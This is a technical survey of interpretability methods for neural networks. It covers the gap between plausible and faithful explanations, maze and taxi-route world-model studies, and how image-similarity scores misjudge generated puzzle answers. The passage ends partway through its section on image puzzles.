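# Whether pictures of a neural network's outputs make it interpretable, and how to test them

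## What a picture of a network's output can show

A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts on examples until the outputs suit the task. Nobody writes down the steps a trained network takes from input to output, and reading the weights rarely reveals them. Interpretability research tries to recover those steps, or at least a useful account of them. One common method is to make a picture, such as a map, a solved puzzle, a video or colours laid over a photograph. Developers and researchers often present such pictures as a view of the network's reasoning. Whether a picture shows that reasoning depends on what it depicts and how it was made.

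In this report, a *rendering* is a picture, map or video that someone makes from what a network outputs or computes, for people to look at. The simplest kind shows the final output. For example, if a network answers a maze puzzle with a list of cells, colouring those cells shows the route. A rendering may instead show something the network produces before its answer, such as a *visual thought*, which is an image that a model generates while reasoning. It may also show an *internal state*, meaning the numbers that a network computes between input and output (also called activations or latents). Internal states have no natural appearance. For instance, a *world model* is a network, or part of one, that represents an environment's states and how they change. Its forecast of the next second may be a long list of numbers, which someone has to turn into a scene for people to see it.

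### The drawing method

That conversion can add or lose information, even in an ordinary chart. *Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll, 2020) plots world energy use from a table of national statistics for 2000 to 2012. Total use falls steeply in the last year because records are missing. Average use per country rises sharply in the same year because the only countries left in the data are members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies that use more energy than the rest. Neither chart contains a drawing error, and both look plausible enough to publish.

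Kindlmann and Scheidegger (2014), in *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design*, supplied a way to reason about such failures. Write *d* for the data, *v* for the drawing method, α for a change to the data and ω for the change that a viewer sees in the picture. The two should match up:

v(α(d)) = ω(v(d)), with ω large when α matters and negligible when it does not.

A drawing method has a *hallucinator* when a trivial change in the data visibly alters the picture, and a *confuser* when an important change in the data leaves the picture unchanged. According to *What are Table Cartograms Good for Anyway?* (2021), which applies this framework to one family of charts, every visualization has some of both, so a designer has to choose confusers that don't interfere with the task.

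A picture of a network's internal states usually comes from a *decoder*, a model that developers train to turn internal states or other signals into images. The decoder's training also affects what it draws. The *generator prior* is what an image generator tends to draw when its input carries little information. For example, a decoder trained on a million street scenes will tend to draw a road and a sky, whether or not the signal contained either. So an image may be sharp and sensible mostly because of the decoder.

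### The case for looking

People still have good reasons to draw pictures, because very different things can get the same score. In the textbook example, Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets have the same means and variances, but their scatter plots look nothing alike. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) compares generated bedrooms with photographs of real ones by labelling the objects in both and counting how many pixels each type of object fills. A generator called WGAN-GP produced too few beds, curtains and cushions, while another, StyleGAN, got the proportions right. A single quality score could have ranked the two generators, but it would not have shown which objects WGAN-GP underproduced.

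Intermediate steps make the argument stronger, since a person who can see a wrong step may be able to correct it before it does damage. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of concepts chosen by experts and then use those concepts to constrain the answer. In work by Koh and colleagues on knee osteoarthritis, performance on X-rays improved significantly once domain experts edited the model's predictions. Lee and colleagues note two drawbacks of the method, which are that experts must pick the concepts and that the concepts do not transfer easily to other tasks. The visible step in these models is a list of concepts, but the same argument would apply to an image. Correcting the step corrects the answer because the answer has to pass through it. If a network instead produces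 an image alongside its answer, correcting the image may not change the answer.

Even severe critics of pictures concede their value. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) call visualization a potentially "powerful cognitive aid" and say that building understanding requires intuition. They object to researchers who go no further than visualization and intuition.

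### Plausible and faithful

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found researchers calling their models interpretable without defining the term. He sorted what they seemed to mean into two families: *transparency*, which concerns how the model works, and *post-hoc explanation*, which covers whatever else one can extract from a model after training. He put visualizations in the second family. They can be useful without revealing any mechanism. Lipton advised anyone who calls a model interpretable to define the term first. Claims about visible reasoning need a demanding definition, under which interpretability means knowing why an output arose.

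A picture can look excellent and still fail by that definition. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation looks to a person, from *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation can have either without the other. Lipton had already described a game-playing system in which one model chose the moves and a second model, trained on human players' explanations, put the strategy into words. Those words might sound right and have little to do with how the first model chose. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation. That judge may be worse off than one with no explanation.

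Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject testing explanations by whether they help people do their work. For example, a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting words in a text could highlight random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would go with right answers, but every highlight would be a false claim about what the model relied on.

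Recent experiments support this distinction. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tests training methods that steer a model's explanations towards the evidence a person would use. Two of these methods raised plausibility more consistently than fidelity, which is faithfulness measured by disturbing the input and recording how the output changes. A third made models more robust against misleading shortcuts in the data but lowered fidelity. However, faithfulness cannot be measured directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, with conclusions that can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expected perfectly faithful explanations to remain out of reach, because an explanation simplifies and therefore loses something, and they called for judging faithfulness by degree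 rather than as a yes or no.

### Two programs and one path

Suppose two programs solve mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The first searches for the exit by marking every open cell next to the entrance with a 1, every unmarked open cell next to those with a 2, and so on until it reaches the exit. It then follows the numbers back down to find the path. The second looks up the maze in a table and prints the path stored with it.

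If both programs are given a maze that is in the table and has only one route through it, they print the same list of cells, and a drawing routine colours those cells red. The routine receives only the list, so the two pictures are identical. In Kindlmann and Scheidegger's vocabulary, this picture has the worst kind of confuser for interpreting a program, because someone can replace the entire method of solution without changing anything a viewer sees.

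Telling the programs apart requires an *intervention*, which means changing one part of a computation and holding the rest fixed to see whether the output depends on that part. For example, we can put a new wall across the red path and open a gap elsewhere. The search program finds the new route. The table program finds no match or, if it accepts near matches, prints the old path through the new wall. We can also rule out a complete table by counting the possible layouts. Each of the 900 cells is either open or a wall, so there are 2⁹⁰⁰ layouts, a number with 271 digits. No table holds that many, so a program that keeps solving new mazes of this size must be doing something other than pure look-up. A 3 by 3 grid has only 512 layouts, so a complete table would be easy to write, and no test maze would reveal that the program was using one. The only way to find out would be to open the program,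 delete an entry and see whether a path goes missing.

It is not obvious whether an explanation should distinguish the two programs. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, a method that explains two identically behaving models differently must be unfaithful. The red path passes that test but reveals nothing about either program. In the workshop version of *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos and Leavitt noted that many implementations can produce the same mapping from inputs to outputs, and that whether a researcher should want to tell them apart depends on the question. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only needs to get out of this maze, but it does matter to someone who will rely on the program in the next one.

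### Two questions

Any rendering therefore raises two questions, which need different evidence. The first is whether the output is valid or only resembles a target. An output has *validity* if it obeys the rules of its task. Its *target match* is how closely it resembles a reference answer, measured in pixels, image features or distance. An output can match its target closely without being valid. For example, the correct route through a 900-cell maze might go round a single wall cell, while the drawn route cuts straight through it. The drawn route omits three cells of the reference and adds one, so it agrees with the reference on 896 cells, or 99.6 per cent, but it is invalid because it passes through a wall. In a maze with loops, a valid route may also share few cells with the reference. Deciding validity requires a *checker*, a program that tests the output against the rules.

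The other question is whether the picture shows how the network reached the output. A route checker cannot settle this, because a path can be valid or invalid whether or not the picture shows how it arose. A search program that colours each cell as the search reaches it gives a valid path and shows how it found that path, while the table program gives a valid path without showing how. If a bug makes the search treat the walls in the top row as open, the display will show the search going through a wall, because it still runs off the search's own record. The path is then invalid but the picture is faithful, which helps in fixing the bug. An image generator that has picked up the look of solved mazes may draw a neat red line across a wall, which is an invalid path in an image that doesn't show where the line came from.

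In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment similar to the two programs, but with written records of a search instead of pictures. They trained language models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its solution and a step-by-step record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had found it. In the test, the model had to write such a record and then a path. One check tested whether the path was valid. A separate program replayed the record and flagged any illegal step, such as a move into a wall, and any path other than the one the record led to. On new mazes of the same type, 79.9 per cent of the paths were valid, and 97.7 per cent of those came with a valid record.

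The researchers then shuffled the records, so that every training maze came with the record of some other maze, and trained a new model. Its paths were valid 83.3 per cent of the time, but none of the valid paths had a valid record. A model trained without records produced valid paths 10.0 per cent of the time. The irrelevant records thus helped greatly, which shows that a visible step can improve an answer even when the answer does not follow from what the step depicts. An animation of the new model's records would have convincingly shown a search that could not have produced the path.

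The result comes from small models with one task, although Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent findings after fine-tuning a pre-trained model with 8 billion parameters. An invalid record shows that the path did not come from carrying out the recorded steps correctly, but a valid record does not show that the network computed the path from it.

### Claims that could turn out false

Leavitt and Morcos ask that a claim about a network's workings be falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would show it to be wrong. Their example is neurons that respond to a particular feature. No experiment could refute the claim that such neurons are "the foundation" of a network's function, because nobody can say what result would count against it. The claim that such neurons exist is testable but uninformative. A strong version predicts that disabling the neurons that respond to curves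 will reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. The rival hypothesis is that the work is spread over many neurons at once. Similarly, "the network plans its route" becomes a proper hypothesis once it includes a prediction, for example that blocking any corridor on the drawn path will make the network draw a valid detour.

Leavitt and Morcos object mostly to how people choose and read pictures. A researcher who looks through hundreds of images will remember and publish the striking ones, perhaps without meaning to. Viewers can also find what they already believed in a suggestive image, and an evocative graphic gives them a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. Intuition from spaces that can be drawn may also be wrong about those that cannot. For example, a bell curve is concentrated around its centre, but in a space of very many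 dimensions nearly all of the same distribution lies in a thin shell at a distance from the centre. Leavitt and Morcos recommend that researchers show where an example falls among all the others, compare it with a baseline, and quantify the effect. Their criticism also applies to heat maps of what a network responds to.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, still includes in its checklist for authors whether their claims are falsifiable. Moving from pictures to experiments on internal states does not automatically make claims falsifiable. Lee and colleagues observe that many interventions change several behaviours at once, or work on one input but fail on a similar one, and that different features can appear to control the same behaviour.

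One simple safeguard is a *null control*, which runs the same rendering method on a signal known to carry no information to see what it draws anyway. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an example in brain research, in which a standard analysis of the time found regions that responded to human emotions in the scan of a dead fish. The paper runs a similar test on a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. A *probe*, a small model trained to read a chosen fact off a network's internal state, could still distinguish favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones with better than trivial accuracy. The corresponding test for a decoder is to feed it the internal states of an untrained network. If the street scene looks just as good, it came from the generator prior.

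Passing that test is not enough, and *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) calls for a separate test of what the claim implies. For example, a decoder might draw every wall of a maze correctly from a trained network's internal state and produce nothing recognizable from an untrained one. The trained network's state would then contain information about the walls, but the network might not use it to choose a route. Testing that would require erasing a wall from the internal state and checking whether the route changes.

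## A street map reconstructed from a taxi-route model

Manhattan's streets are already mapped, so researchers can compare what a network has learned about them with the real layout. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides, then reconstructed a street map from the models' routes. Nearly 100 per cent of the models' next turns were legal, but the reconstructed map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. Vafa and colleagues concluded that their models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

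Two years later, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the internal states of one of the same models and reported finding an accurate map of Manhattan in them. The paper argues that the model sometimes loses track of its position on this map.

### Learning the streets from directions

New York's taxi regulator published where rides began and ended, but not the routes. Vafa and colleagues matched both ends of each ride to a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, then generated the routes themselves. One data set used the shortest route for each ride. Another added random traffic delays before finding the shortest route, which gave several routes for the same ride. A third used random walks, which start at a random intersection and take random legal turns for up to 100 moves.

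Each training example lists an origin, a destination, the compass directions to follow (such as N, NE or W) and an end marker, but not the intersections along the way. The researchers trained a separate transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on each data set to predict the next item in the list. The shortest-path model had 89.3 million weights, and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

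The models produced valid routes between new pairs of origin and destination 96 to 99 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. A probe could also identify the taxi's current intersection from the network's last layer in 91 to 99 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for an untrained network. The taxi models had therefore learned the map according to the two checks that earlier researchers had used on models trained to play board games: whether the next moves were legal and whether a probe could identify the current state.

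### Why legal next moves are weak evidence

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to play in a full column. A model that picks one of the seven columns at random contains no information about the board. But if the board is 1,000 rows high, this model gives a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because few positions have a full column.

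A test has to look more than one move ahead to expose this. Suppose a column has room for three more disks on one board and four on another. Both boards allow the same next move, and they differ only in whether a fourth disk fits in that column. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result in formal language theory, guarantees that for any two distinct states, some sequence of moves is allowed from one but not the other, though the sequence may be long.

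The same reasoning applies to any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. For a taxi, the state is the current intersection together with the destination. Let Legal(q) be the set of move sequences that the rules allow from state q, and let Model(s) be the set that a model will produce after reading the sequence s. Vafa and colleagues say that the model has *recovered* the world if

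Model(s) = Legal(q), for every state q and every sequence s that leads to q.

Real models give every move at least a tiny probability, so the researchers counted a move as one the model would produce if its probability was above 1 per cent. A model meets the definition if it allows exactly the legal next moves in every situation, but one that is nearly perfect on next moves may still be far from meeting it, as the random Connect-4 player shows.

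They therefore proposed two tests. The *compression* test compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The model should allow the same continuations after both, because the streets ahead don't depend on how the taxi got there. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after the first route, and the pair passed only if every turn in them was still above the 1 per cent cut-off after the second. *Compression precision* is the average pass rate.

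The *distinction* test uses two routes that lead to different states, and the shortest continuations that are legal after the first route but illegal after the second. *Distinction recall* is the share of these continuations that the model also accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. *Distinction precision* is the share of the model's own distinctions that are correct for the real streets. The compression and distinction tests need to be read together. The random Connect-4 player, for example, would pass every compression test because it treats all boards alike, but its distinction recall would be zero.

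The table gives the results for the three taxi models, along with their performance when the researchers forced them to take detours.

| Trained on | Legal next turns | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
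| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| True street map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model separated different states almost perfectly but failed the compression test half the time. When the researchers compared only the next turn, it scored 100 per cent on compression, so its inconsistencies appeared later in the continuations.

The random-walk model's score also depends heavily on the cut-off. Its compression precision was 0.16 at a cut-off of 10 per cent and 0.99 at one in a million, but at the lower cut-off its distinction recall fell to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues conclude that no cut-off reveals a coherent map, which is true by their strict definition. But at a cut-off of one in 10,000, the model scored 0.79 for compression, 1.00 for distinction precision and 0.97 for distinction recall. These scores are much closer to a real map's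 than the headline figure of 0.50. The models trained on shortest paths did badly on distinction at every cut-off.

A trained network can pass these tests. Vafa and colleagues also tried them on two models that other researchers had trained to play the board game Othello. The model trained on artificially generated games scored at least 0.98 on all three measures, but the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression. The two models had scored about equally on the older checks.

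### Drawing the map

For the picture, the researchers chose 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination and sampled one route for each from the model. Their algorithm starts with the intersections in their real positions and no streets between them. It then follows each route from its origin and handles every direction in turn:

1. If the new map already has a street leaving the current intersection in that direction, follow it.
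2. If it has none, and the intersection already has the maximum number of outgoing streets, abandon the route. The main map allowed four, as in the real Manhattan.
3. If the real Manhattan has a street in that direction, add it and follow it.
4. Otherwise, invent a street. Consider every intersection within half a mile and choose the one from which the rest of the route can continue for the most steps.

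These rules favour the model, because the algorithm adds a false street only when a route cannot continue without one. Even so, the algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the random-walk model's 6,400 routes into a single map. Relaxing the limits to eight streets per intersection and a full mile per street reduced that number to 1,323, but the map still contained false streets. Unlike the decoders that turn robots' internal states into images, the algorithm is hand-coded, so anyone can inspect its assumptions.

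Some of the tangle comes from the drawing style. If the algorithm adds a street that leads north but is labelled "south", the drawing shows it leaving southwards and looping back. The wrong label is a real error, but the loop makes it much more noticeable. The number of lines is also a poor way to compare models. The random-walk model's map looks denser than the shortest-path model's partly because its routes are longer, with about 1.58 million directions in total, against 0.98 million.

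Vafa and colleagues tested whether a few wrong turns would make any reconstructed map look this bad. They took a set of valid routes and changed one direction at random in 20 per cent of them, to match the share of the random-walk model's routes that were invalid. They then ran the same algorithm on the full set. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan than the model's map did, so they concluded that the model did not simply have the right map and make occasional transcription errors.

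The control matches the number of faulty routes but not the kind of error in them. When someone changes one direction in a correct route, the remaining directions still fit the real streets from the next intersection onwards, so the algorithm can usually repair the route by inventing a short street to that intersection. A driver who has a perfect map but is mistaken about where the taxi is would give directions that fit the streets around some other intersection, and the algorithm may have to invent a street that leads there. Enough of these errors could produce a tangle from a perfect map, so the control rules out random slips as the cause of the tangle but not mistakes about the taxi's position.

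### Detours

An incoherent map matters more if it makes a model fail at a useful task, so Vafa and colleagues tested whether their models could handle detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the model's chosen turn with a different legal turn that still left a route to the destination. With random detours on 1 per cent of turns, the share of the shortest-path model's routes that were valid fell from 99 to 69 per cent.

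The random-walk model was much more robust. It still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when the researchers replaced half of its turns at random. This fell to 74 per cent when they replaced three-quarters, and to 51 per cent when they always chose the legal turn that the model rated least likely. A route planner with the true map would have kept finding valid routes. These tests show that the models' route-finding is fragile, but not which part of the computation fails.

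### Inside the random-walk model

Beckmann and colleagues did most of their work on the 1.5-billion-weight random-walk model. Its 48 layers successively update a list of 1,600 numbers for each item in the route. For each intersection, the researchers averaged these numbers over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections. The result is the intersection's *feature*, a direction in the 1,600-dimensional space that indicates the taxi is there. To read the taxi's position, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current list of numbers. At layer 18, this method was right at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections, on rides they had not used to compute the averages.

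The features also reflect geography. A linear formula fitted to some intersections predicted the latitude and longitude of the others, explaining 98.8 per cent of the variation in each. The same method explained about half the variation when applied to a network with random weights, so part of the result does not depend on training.

Even if a position can be read from the model, the model might not use it to choose a turn. The researchers tested this with what they call a teleportation edit. They picked two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the same goal but required different moves to reach it. After the taxi arrived at X, they subtracted X's feature from the internal state at layer 11 and added T's, leaving the written route unchanged. If the model uses these features, it should then choose the move that reaches the goal from T instead of the one that reaches it from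 X. It did so in 93.0 per cent of 200 test scenes, compared with 8.0 per cent when they used the features of random intersections and none without the edit. In a larger run of 24,877 scenes, the edit worked more often than not for 94.0 per cent of the intersections tested.

A map also needs to connect its intersections. The *street steering test* checks whether an intersection's feature and a move together activate the feature of the right neighbour. The researchers gave the network a nearly blank prompt, replacing the internal states for the origin, destination and previous step with averages over many rides. They then added one intersection's feature, fed in a legal move and recorded which of 4,516 intersection features grew most. The correct next intersection's feature grew most for 76.6 per cent of the 8,934 streets tested and was among the top five for 93.3 per cent. In a separate test,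 they trained probes on ordinary rides to predict where each legal move would lead, including moves the taxi did not make. The probes were right 89.2 per cent of the time at intersections left out of their training, compared with 0.03 per cent when the researchers shuffled the answers.

Beckmann and colleagues also draw the steering results as a map. It almost inevitably looks like Manhattan, because they place each tested move on its real street and use colour to show how highly the network ranked the correct next intersection. If the network's top answer is an intersection on the other side of the city, only the street's colour changes. Vafa and colleagues draw a mistake as a stray line, so the two pictures would look very different even if they showed the same errors. The percentages and the teleportation edit are better evidence than Beckmann and colleagues' map.

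The model must also choose among legal turns. The researchers found a *goal compass*, a two-dimensional plane within the internal state where the angle gives the direction from the taxi to its destination, with a median error of 18.1 degrees. Setting the compass to a different bearing made the taxi travel roughly that way over the next 12 moves. For goals 18 to 32 moves away, removing the compass cut arrivals from 94 to 23 per cent, although more than 99 per cent of moves remained legal. Removing a random plane of the same size did not affect arrivals. Following the streets and heading for the destination therefore depend on separate parts of the computation.

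### How the position goes wrong

The network has to fit thousands of intersection features into a small part of its internal state. About 244 dimensions hold 90 per cent of the variation among them, so many features overlap. The angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour averages 48 degrees, whereas two unrelated features would be close to 90 degrees apart. Researchers call this arrangement *superposition*. It works well when the signal for the true intersection is strong. When that signal weakens, noise can make the feature of a wrong intersection the most active one, and the model may then output a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but not at the true one.

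Most of these slips are harmless. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar features, a pattern that Beckmann and colleagues call *affordance packing*. If the model's internal position shifts from one intersection that allows turns north and east to another that allows the same turns, a turn north is still legal. The model also uses its record of recent positions, which can correct the error at the next step. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, erasing position information from all earlier steps cut the accuracy of reading the current intersection from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent.

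The 6,400 trips behind the original picture were unusually hard for the model, because their origins and destinations were a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 for rides like those in training. When Beckmann and colleagues generated new rides over similar distances, the model made an illegal move on 8.5 per cent of them. Most of the illegal moves (57.4 per cent) came when a ride had already taken at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such moments made up 5.4 per cent of the test and only 0.1 per cent of ordinary rides.

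The researchers traced about half of the illegal moves to features that overlap with the true one or are active alongside it. In another 29 per cent, the position signal was so corrupted that the strongest wrong feature had almost nothing in common with the right one. A further 16 per cent came late in long rides, when a signal to abandon the ride was also active.

To test the explanation directly, the researchers added the correct intersection's feature to the internal state after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, which removes about two-thirds of the failures. The other tests improved less. Success with adversarial detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, leaving roughly three-quarters of the failures, and compression precision rose from 0.524 to 0.691, leaving roughly two-thirds. Losing position clearly contributes to both kinds of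 failure, but the edit does not show that it is the main cause.

Beckmann and colleagues also examined what the compression test measures. In all 146 pairs of routes, including the 94 that failed, the model's internal state at the end of both routes indicated the correct shared intersection. The failures arose later, in the long continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, compression precision fell from 0.983 to 0.167. A low score may therefore mean that the model loses track of its position later in the trip, even though it represented both routes as ending at the same intersection. This fits Vafa and colleagues' finding that the random-walk model passed when they compared only the next turn.

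### Two definitions of recovery

The random-walk model has not recovered Manhattan's street map by Vafa and colleagues' definition, and Beckmann and colleagues' results confirm this. A model fails that definition if it gives illegal moves probabilities above the cut-off, whatever its internal states contain. Beckmann and colleagues use a different standard, taken from philosophical work on representation. It requires the model to have internal parts that correspond to the intersections and streets in the right arrangement, and to use that correspondence when it acts. A model can meet this standard and still produce illegal moves, such as one that passes through a building.

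The papers conflict over the cause of the bad routes. Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer's "underlying world model is incoherent", and they offer the reconstructed map as a view of it. That map depends only on the routes, and at least two mechanisms could produce routes like these: a bad internal map, or a good map combined with an unreliable sense of position. The reconstructed map can't show which is responsible, but the teleportation edit and the repair experiment favour the second explanation for this model.

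The error counts support the same conclusion. Vafa and colleagues found 20 per cent of the random-walk model's routes invalid, but an invalid route may simply fail to reach its destination. Beckmann and colleagues found that the model reached the goal on 81 per cent of pairs and made an illegal move on only 8.5 per cent of rides, so the other failed rides probably stopped in the wrong place or ran out of moves. Every corrupted route in the control map had an altered direction. The control therefore probably contained more routes with wrong turns than the model's sample did, yet it gave a cleaner map. The difference must come from where the wrong turns led. A better control would give a route planner the true map, introduce errors in its position as often as they occur in the model's, and run the reconstruction algorithm on its routes. If the resulting map were equally tangled, the original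 picture would not be evidence against a good internal map. Neither paper reports such a control.

For the two models trained on shortest paths, the papers largely agree. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position for only 12.7 and 17.1 per cent of intersections, and the models almost always failed on the adversarial detours. In a separate comparison on the shortest-path model, a trained probe read the position with 92.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 53.9 per cent for averages. Yet editing the internal state along the probe's directions succeeded in only 20.5 per cent of teleportation tests, compared with 35.5 per cent for the averages. Vafa and colleagues were right not to treat a good probe score as proof of a working map.

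The accuracy of the random-walk model's map is also in question. In the steering test, the first answer was wrong for almost a quarter of streets, and a printed map with that error rate would be useless. Beckmann and colleagues have reason to think that the test understates the map's accuracy, because it supplies just one earlier position and the model normally uses many. As they trained a smaller model, its top-five score on this test fell from 59.3 to 32.2 per cent while the street probe's accuracy rose from 72.4 to 82.6 per cent. They therefore treat success in the steering test as sufficient evidence of a street map and failure as inconclusive. This means the test can support their claim but never refute it, and Leavitt and Morcos warned against claims of that kind. The street probe is a fairer test because a model can fail it, and both shortest-path models did.

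### Later models on the same streets

Part of the original result came from stopping training early. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller transformers on the same random walks for six passes through the data, because performance had not levelled off after the single pass that Vafa and colleagues used. With ordinary training, compression precision was 0.65 and the model completed 85 per cent of routes with random detours on three-quarters of turns. Training the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next item raised these scores to 0.71 and 95 per cent. When Teoh and colleagues redrew the map with the original algorithm, the false streets were sparse and mostly short.

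The measures disagreed for another model in their comparison, which used a different method of predicting several items at once. It scored only 0.32 on compression but completed 87 per cent of the detour routes. Vafa and colleagues had taken the agreement between their metrics and the detour results as a sign that the metrics worked. Beckmann and colleagues also found that a small model, early in training, scored 0.404 on compression although 98 per cent of its rides left the street network. It got this score because both routes in a pair led to the same bad continuations.

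More training has not fixed models whose data contain only shortest paths. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained several models on that data set, including some that predicted up to eight future items. Between 99.3 and 99.8 per cent of the models' routes were valid, and a probe identified the current intersection with 93 to 97 per cent accuracy. But compression precision was only 0.108 to 0.143, and detours on 1 per cent of turns reduced valid routes to between 69 and 73 per cent.

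The likely reason is that training on shortest paths gives a network little practice with unexpected positions. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) found a similar contrast in a different navigation task. The researchers erased the internal states for all past directions at successive layers. By layer 8, a model trained for foraging had combined the information about its position into one state and no longer depended on the erased ones, while models trained on shortest paths still depended on them. Further training improved one shortest-path model's internal representation and its performance on new problems, but the model remained just as dependent on the list of past directions.

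The behavioural findings of 2024 now have reasonable support. Zhong and colleagues' ordinary model almost exactly reproduced the shortest-path results. For the random-walk model, Beckmann and colleagues got a similar compression score but a better score on adversarial detours (63.1 per cent, compared with 51). The internal findings have much less support, because they come from Beckmann and colleagues' preprint of September 2026, and no other group has yet repeated its probes or edits, although the code is public. The gains that Teoh and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues report for their new training methods also come from preprints. Beckmann and colleagues partly checked Teoh and colleagues' gains by running the original tests on their released models. They found a smaller advantage than reported, with compression at 0.556, compared with 0.523 for ordinary training, and adversarial detours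 at 78.5 per cent, compared with 77.5.

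## Puzzle answers generated as still images

The taxi models answered in compass directions, which a program could compare with Manhattan's streets. An image generator's answer is harder to check because it consists only of pixels, and someone has to decide whether they show a right answer. In a typical test, a model receives a picture of a maze and must return a new picture with the path drawn in red and everything else unchanged. Other puzzles require the model to fill in a Sudoku grid, move one matchstick to correct an equation, or draw the missing cell of a pattern.

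### Comparing two pictures

The cheapest method is to compare the output with a reference picture of the solution. Researchers commonly use these scores:

- *Pixel error* compares the images point by point. It can be the share of pixels that differ, or the average squared difference in colour.
- *LPIPS* runs both images through a network that has learned to recognize objects, and measures how far apart its internal states are at several layers. Its designers weighted these differences to fit people's judgements of similarity. A lower score means that the images are more alike.
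- *DINO* and *CLIP* similarity use networks that turn each image into a single list of numbers. If the lists are a and b, the score is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. DINO's network learned from images alone, and CLIP's learned to match images with captions.
- *FID* compares two whole collections of images. A network turns each image into a list of features. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two collections, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ record how the features vary together, then FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½), where Tr adds up the diagonal entries. Lower is better.

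None of these formulas contains the rules of a puzzle. FID doesn't even compare each answer with the correct one for that puzzle. If a model gave every puzzle in a test the correct answer to a different puzzle in the test, using each answer once, the generated and correct collections would be identical and FID would be zero, the best possible score.

Pixel error can be badly misleading, as a small maze shows. The maze has 5 by 5 cells, each 10 by 10 pixels, so the image contains 2,500 pixels. The outer ring of cells is open, the nine cells inside it are walls, and the route must go from the top left corner to the bottom right. The reference solution colours the nine cells along the top and right edges red.

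Suppose one model draws almost the same route as the reference but cuts the top right corner, leaving out the corner cell and colouring the wall cell diagonally inside it. Only 200 pixels (8 per cent) differ from the reference, but the route is invalid because it passes through a wall. A second model draws a route along the left and bottom edges that is as short as the reference and obeys every rule. It shares only the start and finish cells with the reference, so 1,400 pixels (56 per cent) differ. An image of the maze with no route would differ in only 900 pixels, so it would score better on pixel difference than the valid solution.

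The feature-based scores may not help much, because their networks were trained to recognize what a picture shows, and every one of these pictures shows a small maze. A checker for this maze would be simple to write. It would read the colour of each cell and confirm that the red cells form an unbroken chain from start to finish and that each one is open in the original puzzle. The checker needs the original because an image generator can redraw the maze and leave out a wall. Researchers have written programs of this kind for routes in videos, but most tests of still images use another model as the grader.

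### Similar pictures with wrong answers

*Thinking in Pictures* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far similarity and correctness diverge. Its test, RIG-Bench, contains 2,000 puzzles of 11 types, adapted from existing reasoning tests. In one type, a model receives pictures of an object before and after a change, such as a rotation, and must apply the same change to another object. In another, it receives six photographs of the same kind of interaction and must produce a new picture of that interaction. The instructions specify the form of the answer but not the rule, and the researchers removed any multiple-choice options. Each model had one attempt per puzzle. For video generators, the last frame counted as the answer.

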